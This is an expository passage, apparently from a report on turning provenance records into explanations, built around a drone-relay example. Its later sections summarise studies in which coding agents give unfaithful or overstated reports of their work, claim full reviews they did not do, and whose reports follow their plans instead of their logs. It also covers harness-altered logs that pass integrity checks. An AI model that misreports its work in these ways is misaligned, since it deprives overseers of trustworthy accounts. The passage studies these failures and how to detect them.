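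Participants varied considerably around this average. Individually, only six of the 15 found the richer sentences significantly easier to understand, while eight showed no significant difference and one found them harder. The statistical test treated the 225 judgements as independent, although each participant contributed 15.

The plain sentences were also a weak baseline because they displayed raw identifiers in quotation marks. The cake sentence, for example, read "'/#john' derived '/#cake' by '/#baking'." Tidying up the names but keeping PROV's verbs might have removed much of the difference in scores, and the study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the verbs. Even the garbled "Transporter 92 transported 106 1 radioactive" scored higher than its plain counterpart on all three scales, including grammar. Only the sentence about the vote that "was executioned step" scored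 lower than its plain counterpart on all three.

Richardson also asked participants whether the two sentences in each pair disagreed. Since both came from the same part of the same graph, the answer should always have been no, but they said yes in 20.9% of cases. They said the sentences agreed entirely in only 57.8% of cases.

Some of the reported disagreement is probably noise. In a later study, Richardson asked the same question about pairs of paragraphs with the same sentences in opposite orders, and readers still reported disagreement in 10.6% of cases. More than half of those answers came from one person who said yes every time. Without that person the rate would be about 5%, so confusion over the question probably doesn't explain all of the 20.9%.

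Richardson attributes this to participants reading meaning into the raw identifiers that the richer sentences had dropped, and the missing "Up" fits this explanation well. If that is right, readers sometimes preferred the wording that told them less, and an operator who sees only the richer sentence could not tell that information was missing.

### Telling events forwards or backwards

If an explanation has several sentences, they also need an order. To see how people order their explanations, Richardson asked five members of the university's provenance research group to explain ten graphs aloud. The graphs had between 5 and 24 nodes. The experts saw each graph as a diagram, had a minute to study it, and then spoke for as long as they liked.

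Three of the five experts mostly described events in chronological order. The other two started with the final result and then explained how it came about, moving both backwards and forwards in time. For example, when a graph recorded how an app turned somebody's weight measurements into a chart, an expert from the first group began with the person and their database, while one from the second began with the finished chart.

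All five experts tended to follow the layout of the page, starting from either the top left or the bottom right. Diagrams of this kind put the oldest items at the top left and the newest at the bottom right, so it is hard to tell whether the experts were following time or just the layout.

Richardson then tested both directions on 18 readers from the same department as before. Each reader compared ten pairs of paragraphs, 6 to 26 sentences long. The two paragraphs in each pair had the same sentences in opposite orders.

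| | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred the forward order | 42.8% |
| Preferred the backward order | 26.1% |
| Preferred neither | 31.1% |
| Logical order | Forward rated significantly higher |
| Fluidity | No significant difference |
| Ease of understanding | No significant difference |

Richardson concludes that systems should describe events in chronological order by default, but calls for more work on how to do it. The evidence for this default is fairly weak, and two features of the paragraphs weaken it further.

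The program ordered the sentences with a topological sort rather than by time. The sort lists the nodes so that each comes before everything it depended on, and the program placed each sentence by whichever of its nodes comes first in that list. Reversing the result gives the "forward" version, which puts causes before effects along any one chain but doesn't determine the order of events on separate branches. In one forward paragraph, a correction that started on 31 March appears well before a chart from 2 March. A program that has recorded times could use them to order the branches.

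The backward paragraphs had a different handicap, which was that all the templates used the simple past tense. "Derek illustrated chart 1 from composition" was followed by "Derek composed composition", as though the composing came second. A person telling the story backwards would write "had composed". The missing "had" may partly explain the readers' preference.

The simple past would also mislead in the relay case, because "The task manager re-tasked a second vehicle. The plan monitor requested a relay" suggests that the request came after the re-tasking. The rhetorical trees in the previous section avoided this with "had requested" and "had warned". A program can do the same by using "had" whenever a sentence describes an event earlier than the one in the previous sentence.

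The readers also had nothing to do with the information except rate it. An operator usually has a question, and the best order depends on it. Someone who asks "Why did that vehicle move?" wants the reason near the start, while someone taking over a shift may be better served by the events in sequence. For the relay, a designer could combine the two by giving the result first and then telling the rest forwards:

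"A second vehicle has left its job so it can relay communications. The policy checker had warned that the surveillance drone was about to go out of range. The plan monitor then requested a relay, and the task manager called a relay play."

This resembles what two of the five experts did, but Richardson's readers compared only the pure forward and backward versions.

Both reader studies drew on a small group of technically educated people at one university, many of whom had or were studying for a doctorate. Neither included operators, which is a notable gap because British and American defence research bodies funded the work, and Richardson wanted to help commanders judge the reports they receive, often over a voice channel. Ratings also can't show whether an explanation helps anyone do their job. Richardson describes a stricter test from an earlier project, in which a program wrote personalised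 letters to smokers and a clinical trial measured whether they quit. An equivalent test for the relay would give operators an episode in which the track report was out of date, and measure whether they find the fault sooner with one wording or order than with another.

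## Language models as writers of the explanation

Templates can express only what a designer prepared them for. A language model can put almost any part of a graph into readable English and answer follow-up questions, but it can also write sentences the graph doesn't support. How often this happens depends largely on the model's input. A designer can give it finished template sentences to rewrite, a selected part of the graph to describe, or a way to query the whole graph.

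### Rewriting template sentences

In the most cautious design, a template program writes the explanation and the model only smooths it. For the relay, the input could be the three template sentences from the previous section. The model might return this:

"The policy checker raised an alert based on a track report and the range policy. The plan monitor then requested a communications relay, and the task manager reassigned a second vehicle to provide it."

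This reads better, but it adds two claims. "Led" turns the use of a report into a cause, and "to provide it" adds a purpose, which the ten relations don't record.

The main constraints on a language model that writes the explanation are a short input and an instruction to add nothing. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes such a prompt for explaining a question-answering model's answers. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the passages that mattered most, with instructions to write one concise sentence and use only facts in the evidence. It also includes the suggested wording "The model appears to rely on", which keeps the claim no stronger than the evidence. A prompt for provenance could similarly list the verbs the model may use for each relation.

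Errors from the template stage carry over into the language model's version. If a template program has already shortened "UpVote" to "Vote", the model can't restore the missing word. It may also tidy "was executioned step" into a normal sentence, which removes the only sign of the error. A program can check that every name and number in the template text also appears in the model's version, and show the template text if one is missing. Nobody appears to have published error rates for this design on provenance text.

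### Describing a selected part of the graph

In the second design, a program selects the relevant relations and gives them to the model as a list, usually with instructions and a few examples. The model then chooses the order, grouping and wording. It can mistakenly leave out a relation, change a name, reverse who did what to whom, or add a plausible detail that isn't in the list.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors on standard collections of small graphs. It compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 mini and Nemotron-3-Ultra, each given three examples, with two other models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on this one task. Two more language models judged the results. On the main collection, the judges found unfaithful content in 2–10% of the general-purpose models' texts and 12–23% of the fine-tuned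 models' texts.

Human annotators found a different pattern of errors in 110 texts by Nemotron-3-Ultra. The model changed no names, reversed no relations and left something out only once, but nine of the texts contained an unsupported elaboration, a plausible addition that was not in the graph. Across the two systems that the annotators checked, the judges flagged only one of twelve unsupported elaborations. One judge flagged six of Nemotron's texts, but the annotators found an error in only one of them. The judges' percentages are therefore useful as rates of contradictions and garbled names, which is how Priyanka and colleagues interpret them, but not as rates of unsupported elaboration.

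Some of the elaborations the judges caught elsewhere came from using a slightly stronger word than the graph did. For example, a graph recorded a person's "club", and the text said the person "plays for" it. The equivalent for provenance would be turning "used" into "relied on".

These test graphs had at most seven relations, so even the relay graph, with ten, is larger than any of them. For one fine-tuned model, the share of unfaithful texts rose from 8% on graphs with one or two relations to 26% on graphs with four or more. Errors rose more slowly for the general-purpose models, but Priyanka and colleagues expect omissions and inventions to become more common with larger graphs.

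Giving the model the links between facts can reduce omissions. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), GPT-4o explained results from two optimisation programs. With only a set of conflicting constraints as input, its explanations contained 64% of the required content for one program and 69% for the other. With a graph of how the reasons connected, they contained 84% and 85%, and those for the first program were about a third longer. When there were fewer than five reasons, the model could give a complete explanation without the graph.

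A long agent log needs more preparation than this. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) used 548 logs of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to explain each whole log directly, it produced nothing usable for 18% of the logs, even after twenty attempts. An annotator checked 26 of its explanations against the logs and rejected 46% as unfaithful.

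Their alternative had the same model work through the log one step at a time. For each requirement in the user's question, the model proposed an answer to whether the agent had treated it as settled, and cited evidence with a pointer to the log entry. An ordinary program discarded proposals with invalid pointers and assembled the rest into a structured report. The model then wrote the explanation from that report alone. The annotator rejected none of the 32 explanations in the sample.

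Most of this improvement came from the checking, not from the report's format. When the model filled in the same form in one go, its reports scored 0.06 out of 1 for agreement with a human's version, while the step-by-step reports scored 0.82. The evidence is limited because one small model wrote everything, the human sample covered only twelve questions, and the annotator's reference used the same format as the pipeline, which may have favoured the pipeline.

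### Querying the graph and then answering

In the third design, the model doesn't receive the records at all. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, built a conversational system of this kind for scientific workflows:

1. A program keeps a schema, which lists the fields in the records with their types and a few sample values.
2. The user asks a question in ordinary English. The model receives it with the schema, some examples and written guidelines, such as which field to use for start times.
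3. The model writes a short query.
4. A program runs the query on the recent records.
5. The user sees a table, a plot or a summary, along with the query itself.

Because the model is given only the schema, the prompt stays the same size however many records there are. The facts in the answer come from the records. Errors occur mainly at the third step, where the query may not match the question, and at the fifth, where the model describes the result.

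Both kinds of error appeared when a scientist asked the system ten questions about a chemistry workflow that analysed ethanol. When asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, GPT-4 wrote a query that added up the atoms in the molecule and all its fragments, so the answer was 81 instead of 9. The records contained no units for energy, so the model guessed them, correctly giving kcal/mol in one answer and wrongly giving kJ/mol in another. Two of the ten answers were wrong outright, and a third answer had the wrong unit.

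An operator could easily get an answer like the 81 atoms. If the operator asks "How many vehicles changed jobs this morning?", a model might write a query that counts new taskings, so a vehicle that changed jobs three times would count as three vehicles. The answer would look normal. Showing the query helps only if the operator can read it and has the time.

Souza and colleagues also tested five models on twenty questions for which people had written correct queries. GPT-4 scored 0.06 out of 1 with only basic instructions and 0.97 with examples, the schema, sample values and guidelines. The guidelines made the biggest difference. The team had refined the prompts by repeatedly running the same twenty questions, so scores on new questions would probably be lower. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should write better queries.

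Questions about how tasks depend on one another were the most error-prone, and the team left tracing causes over several steps to later work. Answering "Why did that vehicle move?" requires this kind of tracing. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the model a function that traces the graph backward, so that the model only has to choose the starting node.

*GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a way to make these answers easier to inspect. The model writes a query, and the database returns each answer with an expression that identifies the statements behind it and how they combined. The user can follow each statement back to the source text, or edit the query and see what changes. This shows how the database reached the answer, but not whether the query was the right one, so the figure of 81 atoms would still have come with a valid derivation.

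*Workflow Cards* (2026) compares the second and third designs. A workflow card is a summary of one run that a program prepares in advance from the provenance. Two models answered 17 questions about a climate-forecasting workflow, either from the card or by querying the same records through a schema. The answers averaged about 0.87 out of 1 with the card and 0.45 with querying. But the same team wrote the questions and refined the card's template by testing it on them, so the card was tuned to those questions. The study covered one workflow, and only one person checked the automatic ratings. A prepared summary is probably better for questions a designer can foresee, but other questions still need a query.

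### Checking a text claim by claim

With any of the three designs, a checker can compare the finished text with the graph. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, sort the results into four groups. A relation is correct if the text expresses it accurately, incorrect if the text gets it wrong, and omitted if the text leaves it out. A claim is extra if it has no counterpart in the data. For a provenance graph, the procedure would be:

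1. Split the text into claims small enough for a single relation to support.
2. Match each claim to a relation, and compare the names, the direction and the tense.
3. Flag every claim that is incorrect or extra.
4. List the relations that the text omitted.

Two scores summarise the result. Precision is the share of the text's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the graph's relations that the text expresses correctly:

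precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

Suppose a model wrote this about the relay:

"The policy checker ran a check and raised an alert. The plan monitor picked up the alert and requested a communications relay. A relay play used the request and re-tasked a second vehicle because it was the nearest vehicle."

| Claim | Matching relation |
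|---|---|
| The policy checker ran the policy check. | 8 |
| The policy check produced an alert. | 3 |
| The plan monitor did the plan monitoring. | 9 |
| Plan monitoring used the alert. | 4 |
| Plan monitoring produced a relay request. | 5 |
| The play call used the relay request. | 6 |
| The play call produced a new tasking for a second vehicle. | 7 |
| The play chose that vehicle because it was the nearest. | None |

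Seven of the eight claims match, so precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. The graph has ten relations, so recall is 7/10, or 70%. The text omits the track report (relation 1), the range policy (relation 2) and the task manager's responsibility for the play call (relation 10). If it had credited the relay request to the task manager instead of the plan monitor, relation 9 would have been incorrect and the scores would have fallen to 6/8 and 6/10.

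Despite the text's 87.5% precision, its one unsupported claim is the only part that answers "Why that vehicle?" An operator who wanted to know this would get an invented reason along with seven accurate details. Removing that claim would raise precision to 100% and leave the question unanswered, which is right because the graph contains no answer.

The omissions don't affect precision. An explanation consisting only of "The policy checker ran a check" would score 100%, even if the track report behind the check was out of date.

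A text can mislead even when every fact in it matches the graph. "The plan monitor requested a relay because the policy checker raised an alert" contains two events, and both are in the graph. If the fact checker splits the sentence at "because" and ignores the word, the sentence scores 100%. So would the unsupported "because the tests failed" from the earlier coding-agent example. The fact checker should treat each "because", "so" or "in response" as a separate claim that requires a derivation link. Relation 12 provides one for the relay request. A derivation link doesn't prove a cause, but it is better support than two events in sequence.

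Recall depends on how the designer drew the graph. Adding the four derivation links from the earlier section would reduce it from 7/10 to 7/14 without any change to the text. A short explanation is also supposed to omit some relations, so it makes more sense to measure recall over the relations that the selection step chose, or over a short list of relations that the operator must always be told about.

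### Who does the checking

People can check a sample of texts, but a live system needs a program to check them automatically. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older approach that converts the text into a graph and compares it with the source graph. This can detect additions and omissions, but it fails when the program parses a sentence incorrectly.

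Another language model could do the checking instead, but simply asking one to find errors works poorly for invented content. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on texts and data that they had altered to disagree. It scored 82 out of 100 for finding omitted relations and 18 for finding extra claims, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Priyanka's judges had the same weakness. A checker can look for omissions by working through a list, but it has no list of extra claims to look for. Much smaller models that Efimov-Zhang's team had fine-tuned for the task scored about 81 on extra claims, although they had trained on the same kinds of artificial errors.

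Checking claims one by one also helps a model find unfaithful ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports and the logs of their work. The model found 60% of the unfaithful claims when it was simply asked whether it could find any. A detector that used the same model but checked each claim against the log, guided by a list of typical errors, found 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

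Checkers can disagree about what counts as support. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The human annotators accepted the file's creation as a normal side effect, but the detector required direct evidence of the file. A similar question arises if the relay text includes the claim that the second vehicle "left its job", since the graph has a node for the new tasking but none for the old one. A designer has to decide which such inferences to allow.

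### Models compared with templates

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Often stiff, unless someone wrote them for the application | Usually good, even when the content is wrong |
| Cost | Hours of design for each sentence, then almost nothing | Little design for each sentence, but a model call for every text and more for checking |
| Repeatability | The same graph gives the same text, unless the program picks phrases at random | The wording can change from one run to the next |
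| Checkability | A designer can check each template once | Every new text needs its own check |

The difference in cost depends on how often the same kind of event recurs. Huynh and colleagues spent hours on each sentence, which is little work for a bank that will use the sentence a million times but a lot for an incident that happens once. The model in Souza's system answered in about two seconds, but its full prompt and answer used more than 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Vineis's pipeline calls a model for every step of the log.

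Souza's team ran each test query three times because a model's answers vary slightly even at the setting meant to remove randomness. This variation matters when two operators ask about the same event and one is told it happened "after the alert" while the other is told it happened "because of the alert".

The clearest advantage of templates over language models is that their output is easier to check. In Richardson's system, each sentence comes with its coverage set, so a program can look up which relations the sentence expresses. A designer can have a language model attach relation numbers to each sentence, as Vineis's pipeline does with its pointers. A program can then confirm that the relations exist, but not that the sentence describes them correctly.

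A sensible design for the relay would use templates to announce the re-tasking and a model to answer follow-up questions. The operator would then have at least one text with predictable wording.

### When the agent writes its own account

In all of this work, the writer was separate from the agent. With coding agents, the model that did the work usually also writes the report. It may have information that the log lacks, such as the options it considered, but its reports are often unreliable even about events the log records.

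Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Most of these (69%) overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Another 7% presented a cause that the evidence did not establish. In one case, an assistant model had suggested that a particular audio component might be the source of a playback problem, and the final report presented this suggestion as fact.

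*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks that were long but feasible. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. Checking only the claims in a report would miss such omissions. Agents that falsely claimed a full review overlooked planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had looked at every file.

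Short reports leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about 9% of their actions, which is unsurprising when a typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. An operator who had read the plan would then wrongly take the report as confirmation that the agent had followed it. The study also gives reason to be cautious about automatic checking, because a language model accepted 67% of a sample of claims as supported by the log, while a person accepted only 36%.

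A separate language model that writes the explanation from the log avoids the agent's tendency to report what it planned instead of what it did, provided the model doesn't treat the plan as a record of what happened. The agent's report can still go into the graph as an entity attributed to the agent, so the explanation can present the report's contents as the agent's statement.

Suppose a language model had chosen the relay vehicle and then written "because it was the nearest vehicle". The claim might be true, but it would match none of the ten relations. If the recorder also logged the candidate vehicles and their distances, a checker could confirm that the vehicle was the nearest, but not that the model chose it for that reason.

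## What the record can establish about what happened

If an explanation of the relay matches the graph exactly, with every name correct and a link behind every claim, the operator knows what the graph contains. Whether events happened that way depends on how much can be inferred from each link and on whether the graph is complete and accurate.

### Influence and cause

Relations 1 and 3 do not establish that the alert derives from the track report, so they cannot support the stronger claim that "the policy checker raised the alert because of the track report." *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) allows a program to infer use and generation from a derivation that names its activity, but it includes no rule for inferring a derivation from use and generation.

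The first version of the Open Provenance Model, PROV's predecessor, did have such a rule. *WasDerivedFrom Cannot be Inferred* (Moreau, 2009) showed that the rule fails because an activity can produce an output before one of its inputs exists. Suppose the recorder treats plan monitoring as a single activity that lasts all morning, produces one relay request at 10:00 and uses an alert at 11:40. Under the old rule, a program could infer that the 10:00 request came from the 11:40 alert. All seven people who voted on the question agreed that the rule's inference was incorrect. Moreau explains that the definitions are this loose so that a designer can merge several activities into a coarser one without making the graph false.

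An activity can also use the same entity twice. If the policy checker read the track report once before raising the alert and once afterwards, only the first reading could have contributed to the alert. Klyne (2012) observed on the PROV working group's mailing list that separate statements about use and generation do not necessarily identify the path of a derivation. A PROV derivation can therefore name the particular use and generation involved.

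Relations 11 to 14 add the derivations missing from the original relay graph. A program still can't conclude from them that the new tasking derives from the track report, because derivation in PROV is not transitive. For example, an alert might take the drone's position from a track report and its call sign from a mission list, and a maintenance log might then copy only the call sign. The log entry derives from the alert, and the alert from the track report, but nothing in the log entry came from the track report. An explanation can therefore report each derivation in a chain, but needs separate evidence to claim that the last item derives from the first.

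Even a direct derivation does not establish a cause in the sense that usually matters to an operator. Under the PROV constraints, derivation, usage and attribution each imply that one thing influenced another, but not that the result would have been different without that influence. If three track reports arrived within a minute, all placing the drone near its limit, the alert may derive from the last report even if it would have appeared without it.

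### What a replay adds

*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) compares provenance graphs with structural causal models, in which each node has a function that computes its value from the nodes before it. Anyone with such a model can change an input and work out the new result. A provenance graph contains the values from one run, and it may reproduce that run perfectly without predicting anything about other runs. Cheney gives the extreme case of a graph that contains the correct result but no links to the inputs.

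In the relay case, suppose the policy checker predicts how far away the drone will be and raises an alert if the distance exceeds the limit. On the recorded run, the prediction was 52 kilometres and the limit was 50. The relay graph contains the track report, the policy and the alert, but not the comparison, so a program that had only the graph could not work out what the checker would do at 48 kilometres. Rerunning the software with one thing changed could answer that:

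| Change in the replay | Possible result | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The track report places the drone five kilometres closer | No alert and no re-tasking | The re-tasking depended on the reported position. |
| Another aircraft's track report is different | The same alert | The check used that report, but this change to it made no difference. |
| The alert is suppressed and the inputs stay the same | The plan monitor still requests a relay | Something other than the alert was enough to prompt a relay. |

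The last row is an intervention on an intermediate value, a distinctive feature of causal models. It can reveal causes that changing one input at a time would miss. Cheney's example is a calculation that divides by (x² − 1)y when x is 1 and y is 0. Changing only x or only y still leaves a division by zero. Similarly, if a range alert and a weak radio signal were each enough to trigger the relay, removing only one would change nothing, and an operator who tested them separately might wrongly decide that neither mattered.

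A replay tests only the change that somebody made, and it needs the original conditions. Cheney points out that the computing environment is also an input, and that nobody can feasibly record all of it. Replaying the command software can show what the software would have decided, but not whether the drone would have lost contact.

Deleting something from the graph, as when a DIVE user switches off a source, is cheaper than a replay but tests less. Friedman and colleagues tried this on the Shop3 plan with two vehicles, removing in turn all the image-taking actions, the terrain map and the flying vehicle. The goal kept some support in two of the three cases. For each action or goal m, their software stores E(m), the collection of sets of assumptions that would each be enough to support m. To test whether m needs the items in N, it discards every set that contains any of them:

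E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

If nothing remains, at least one item in N was necessary to the plan as recorded, but a planner starting again without the flying vehicle might find a route that was never in the graph.

### Why this vehicle and not another

The relay graph would be the same, down to the derivation links, whether the task manager compared three vehicles and took the nearest or took the first free vehicle on an alphabetical list, provided both methods picked the same vehicle. No program could therefore work out from the graph which method the task manager used.

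Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their planner. Its record contains only the plan it returned, not the options it discarded, so they consider "Why didn't you do something else?" outside their system's scope. They suggest that a planner could explain some of its choices if it also recorded its decision points and the constraints at each one.

For the relay, the recorder would have to log the candidate vehicles, their distances, and the rule for choosing among them. If a closer vehicle never became a candidate because its fuel report was missing, the record would also have to include that earlier step to explain why the vehicle wasn't chosen.

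### When the record is false

The two versions of the episode left one true but incomplete graph. A graph can also be false, and checking its form won't reveal this. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, studies decision records, which preserve the step by which somebody gave a disputed item a status, such as "accepted" for a label in a dataset. The paper separates four properties of such a record:

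- **Conformance** means that the record has the required structure, that its answers aren't empty and that its parts agree. A program can check this.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Only a reader can judge this.
- **Fidelity** means that what the record states about the decision is true. Establishing it takes something outside the record.
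- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right. A record can be adequate and true even if the decision was wrong.

Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 variants of them, each with one defect. The variants went through four checks. The first validated them against the record format's schema, and the other three tested their content more closely.

| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema | Rejected by at least one check |
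|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field that the subject area requires is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts of the record conflict | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, as the paper states, so the perfect score in the last column isn't evidence that the checks would work on real records. A separate test, in which Brandes falsified a record, is more informative. In the original record, three annotators had split two to one over a label, and a model's suggestion agreed with the minority. Brandes changed the record so that the annotators and the model all agreed, and described the decision as unanimous. The false version passed all four checks and read like an adequate record. A reader could detect the changes only by comparing the record with another source, such as the annotation platform's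 log.

PROV's validity check has the same limitation. Cheney, Missier and colleagues describe a valid graph as a consistent history and compare validity to consistency in logic. If somebody changed the time on the track report from 11:30 to 11:39, the relay graph would still be valid, and an explanation would present a ten-minute-old position as a fresh one.

People sometimes alter records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to fit their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The survey shows that a requirement to keep records can change the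 behaviour they describe, but it can't show how common falsification is, because it recruited people online and relied on their own accounts. An operator who knows that supervisors review every breach of the working agreement might widen the agreement until nothing counts as a breach.

### When the record leaves something out

An accurate record can still mislead readers if it leaves something out. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examine how to check a claim such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone opens a log, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

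In their fictional example, a firm's agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve a permission for each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the permission must name the recipient and the file. The agent keeps a log, a separate authorization server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The claim is that every such email in March followed the policy.

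| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step, but there are no logs of what it sent. | The March claim is undecidable. |
| All three logs agree on one email, and the server recorded the permission first. | This email followed the policy. |
| The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no permission. | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
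| The server's log for the hour in question was lost. | This email is undecidable. |
| The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's signed log, and a person may have used the same account. | This email is undecidable. |

One violation is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that every recorded email complied and that the records cover every email. The agent's own log can't provide evidence that it is complete. The proof by Zhao and colleagues uses the same reasoning as the two versions of the relay. For any log in which every email has a permission, there is a possible second history in which the agent also sent one forbidden email and left it out. The log is identical in both histories, so a checker that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both. If that verdict is "supported", it is wrong about the second history.

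For the relay, an operator might claim that the system re-tasked vehicles in March only when the working agreement allowed it. A single re-tasking without permission in the provenance graph would contradict that claim. Supporting it would require comparing the graph with a record from outside the command system, such as the vehicles' flight logs. Any change of course with no matching tasking in the graph would need an explanation.

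### Signatures, second recorders and copies

Developers often propose signed logs as the remedy. A signature shows who supplied the entries. In a hash chain, each entry stores a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain unless the writer recomputes the rest. To guard against that, another party can hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. These measures protect entries after the log's author has written them.

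In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the program that writes a log falsifies it. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent. They then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Omissions also occurred without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model's reply contained several, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and a similar reason, tool calls were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

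Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. The model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A second recorder did much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the computer, and kept the log where the harness could not reach it. A program then compared this log with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. On runs with a model the team had not used before, under rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations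 and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but 37 of the 115 clean records triggered an alarm until the team added exemptions.

What the second recorder can establish depends on where it sits. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. The log of processes still held the test's original exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, which exposed all 11 cases. However, a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the outside log contains its exit code but not its text. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

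Allied IMPACT's recorder was separate from the components it recorded. If the policy checker later produced a different explanation of its alert, investigators could check it against the message logged at the hub. But the hub would log a false position just as it would a true one, and it would not record anything that bypassed it. The recorder was also part of the same system as the components, so its log would be weaker evidence in a dispute about the people who ran that system.

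Copies held by other parties can help show whether a log's operator has rewritten it. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the outside log byte for byte. This is good evidence that the log's operator had not rewritten those messages. In the relay case, the policy checker, the hub and the plan monitor could each keep a copy of the alert. If one copy differed, an investigator would know that something had changed and could use the other two to help locate the change.

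Three matching copies of the alert establish what it contained, but not that the drone was near its limit, because they all repeat one prediction based on one track report. Evidence of the drone's position would have to come from a separate observation, such as a radar track from another vehicle.

### What a record needs to support a justification

A true and complete account of how the second vehicle came to move would still not show that moving it was acceptable. Brandes proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer. Some concern how the decision arose, such as what evidence the decider considered. Others concern why the result should stand and how far anyone may rely on it. The relay graph answers few of the second kind:

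| Question | In the relay graph | What the recorder could add |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied, and how? | The range policy, as an input | The limit, the predicted distance, and the rule that a predicted breach calls for a relay |
| Who or what decided? | The task manager | The permission it acted under |
| What does the decision cover, and for how long? | The new tasking | The area and the end time |
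| What does the decision not establish? | Nothing | That nobody compared the value of the two jobs |
| What must stay true? | Nothing | That the drone is still following the suspect craft and still needs a relay |
| Who can hear a challenge? | Nothing | The person who can cancel the relay |

A record needs to show how a rule applied as well as name it. Brandes examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave the reasons European law requires for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item fell under the rule. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. For the relay, a record that gave only "range policy" as the reason would be just as unhelpful to an operator who wanted to know whether the drone was one kilometre from the limit or twenty.

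Permission has to cover the particular action. In Zhao and colleagues' email case, a click in the agent's chat window did not authorize the action because the policy required a permission that named the recipient and the file. A general permission to call relay plays might not cover taking a vehicle off a search for survivors, so the working agreement would have to specify which jobs a relay may interrupt. Even a detailed permission would not show that the person who gave it understood the consequences.

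If the track report or the vehicle belonged to another organisation, the record should also identify that organisation. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, argue that tracing data between organisations helps establish who was responsible and who owes an explanation. They add that technology alone cannot settle accountability.

The limits keep people from reading too much into a decision. "Relay approved" could mean that the system may use this vehicle for the next twenty minutes, or that keeping contact matters more than whatever the vehicle was doing. Only the first meaning follows from a working agreement that allows relays. An end time and a list of conditions would also let the operator see when the justification has lapsed, for example because the drone has turned back.

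The reasons should also date from the time of the decision. Brandes takes this rule from administrative law, where American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. An explanation generator could follow the same rule. An hour after the relay, it could describe the range policy more fully, but it should not add that the second vehicle's job was unimportant if nobody had assessed that job beforehand.

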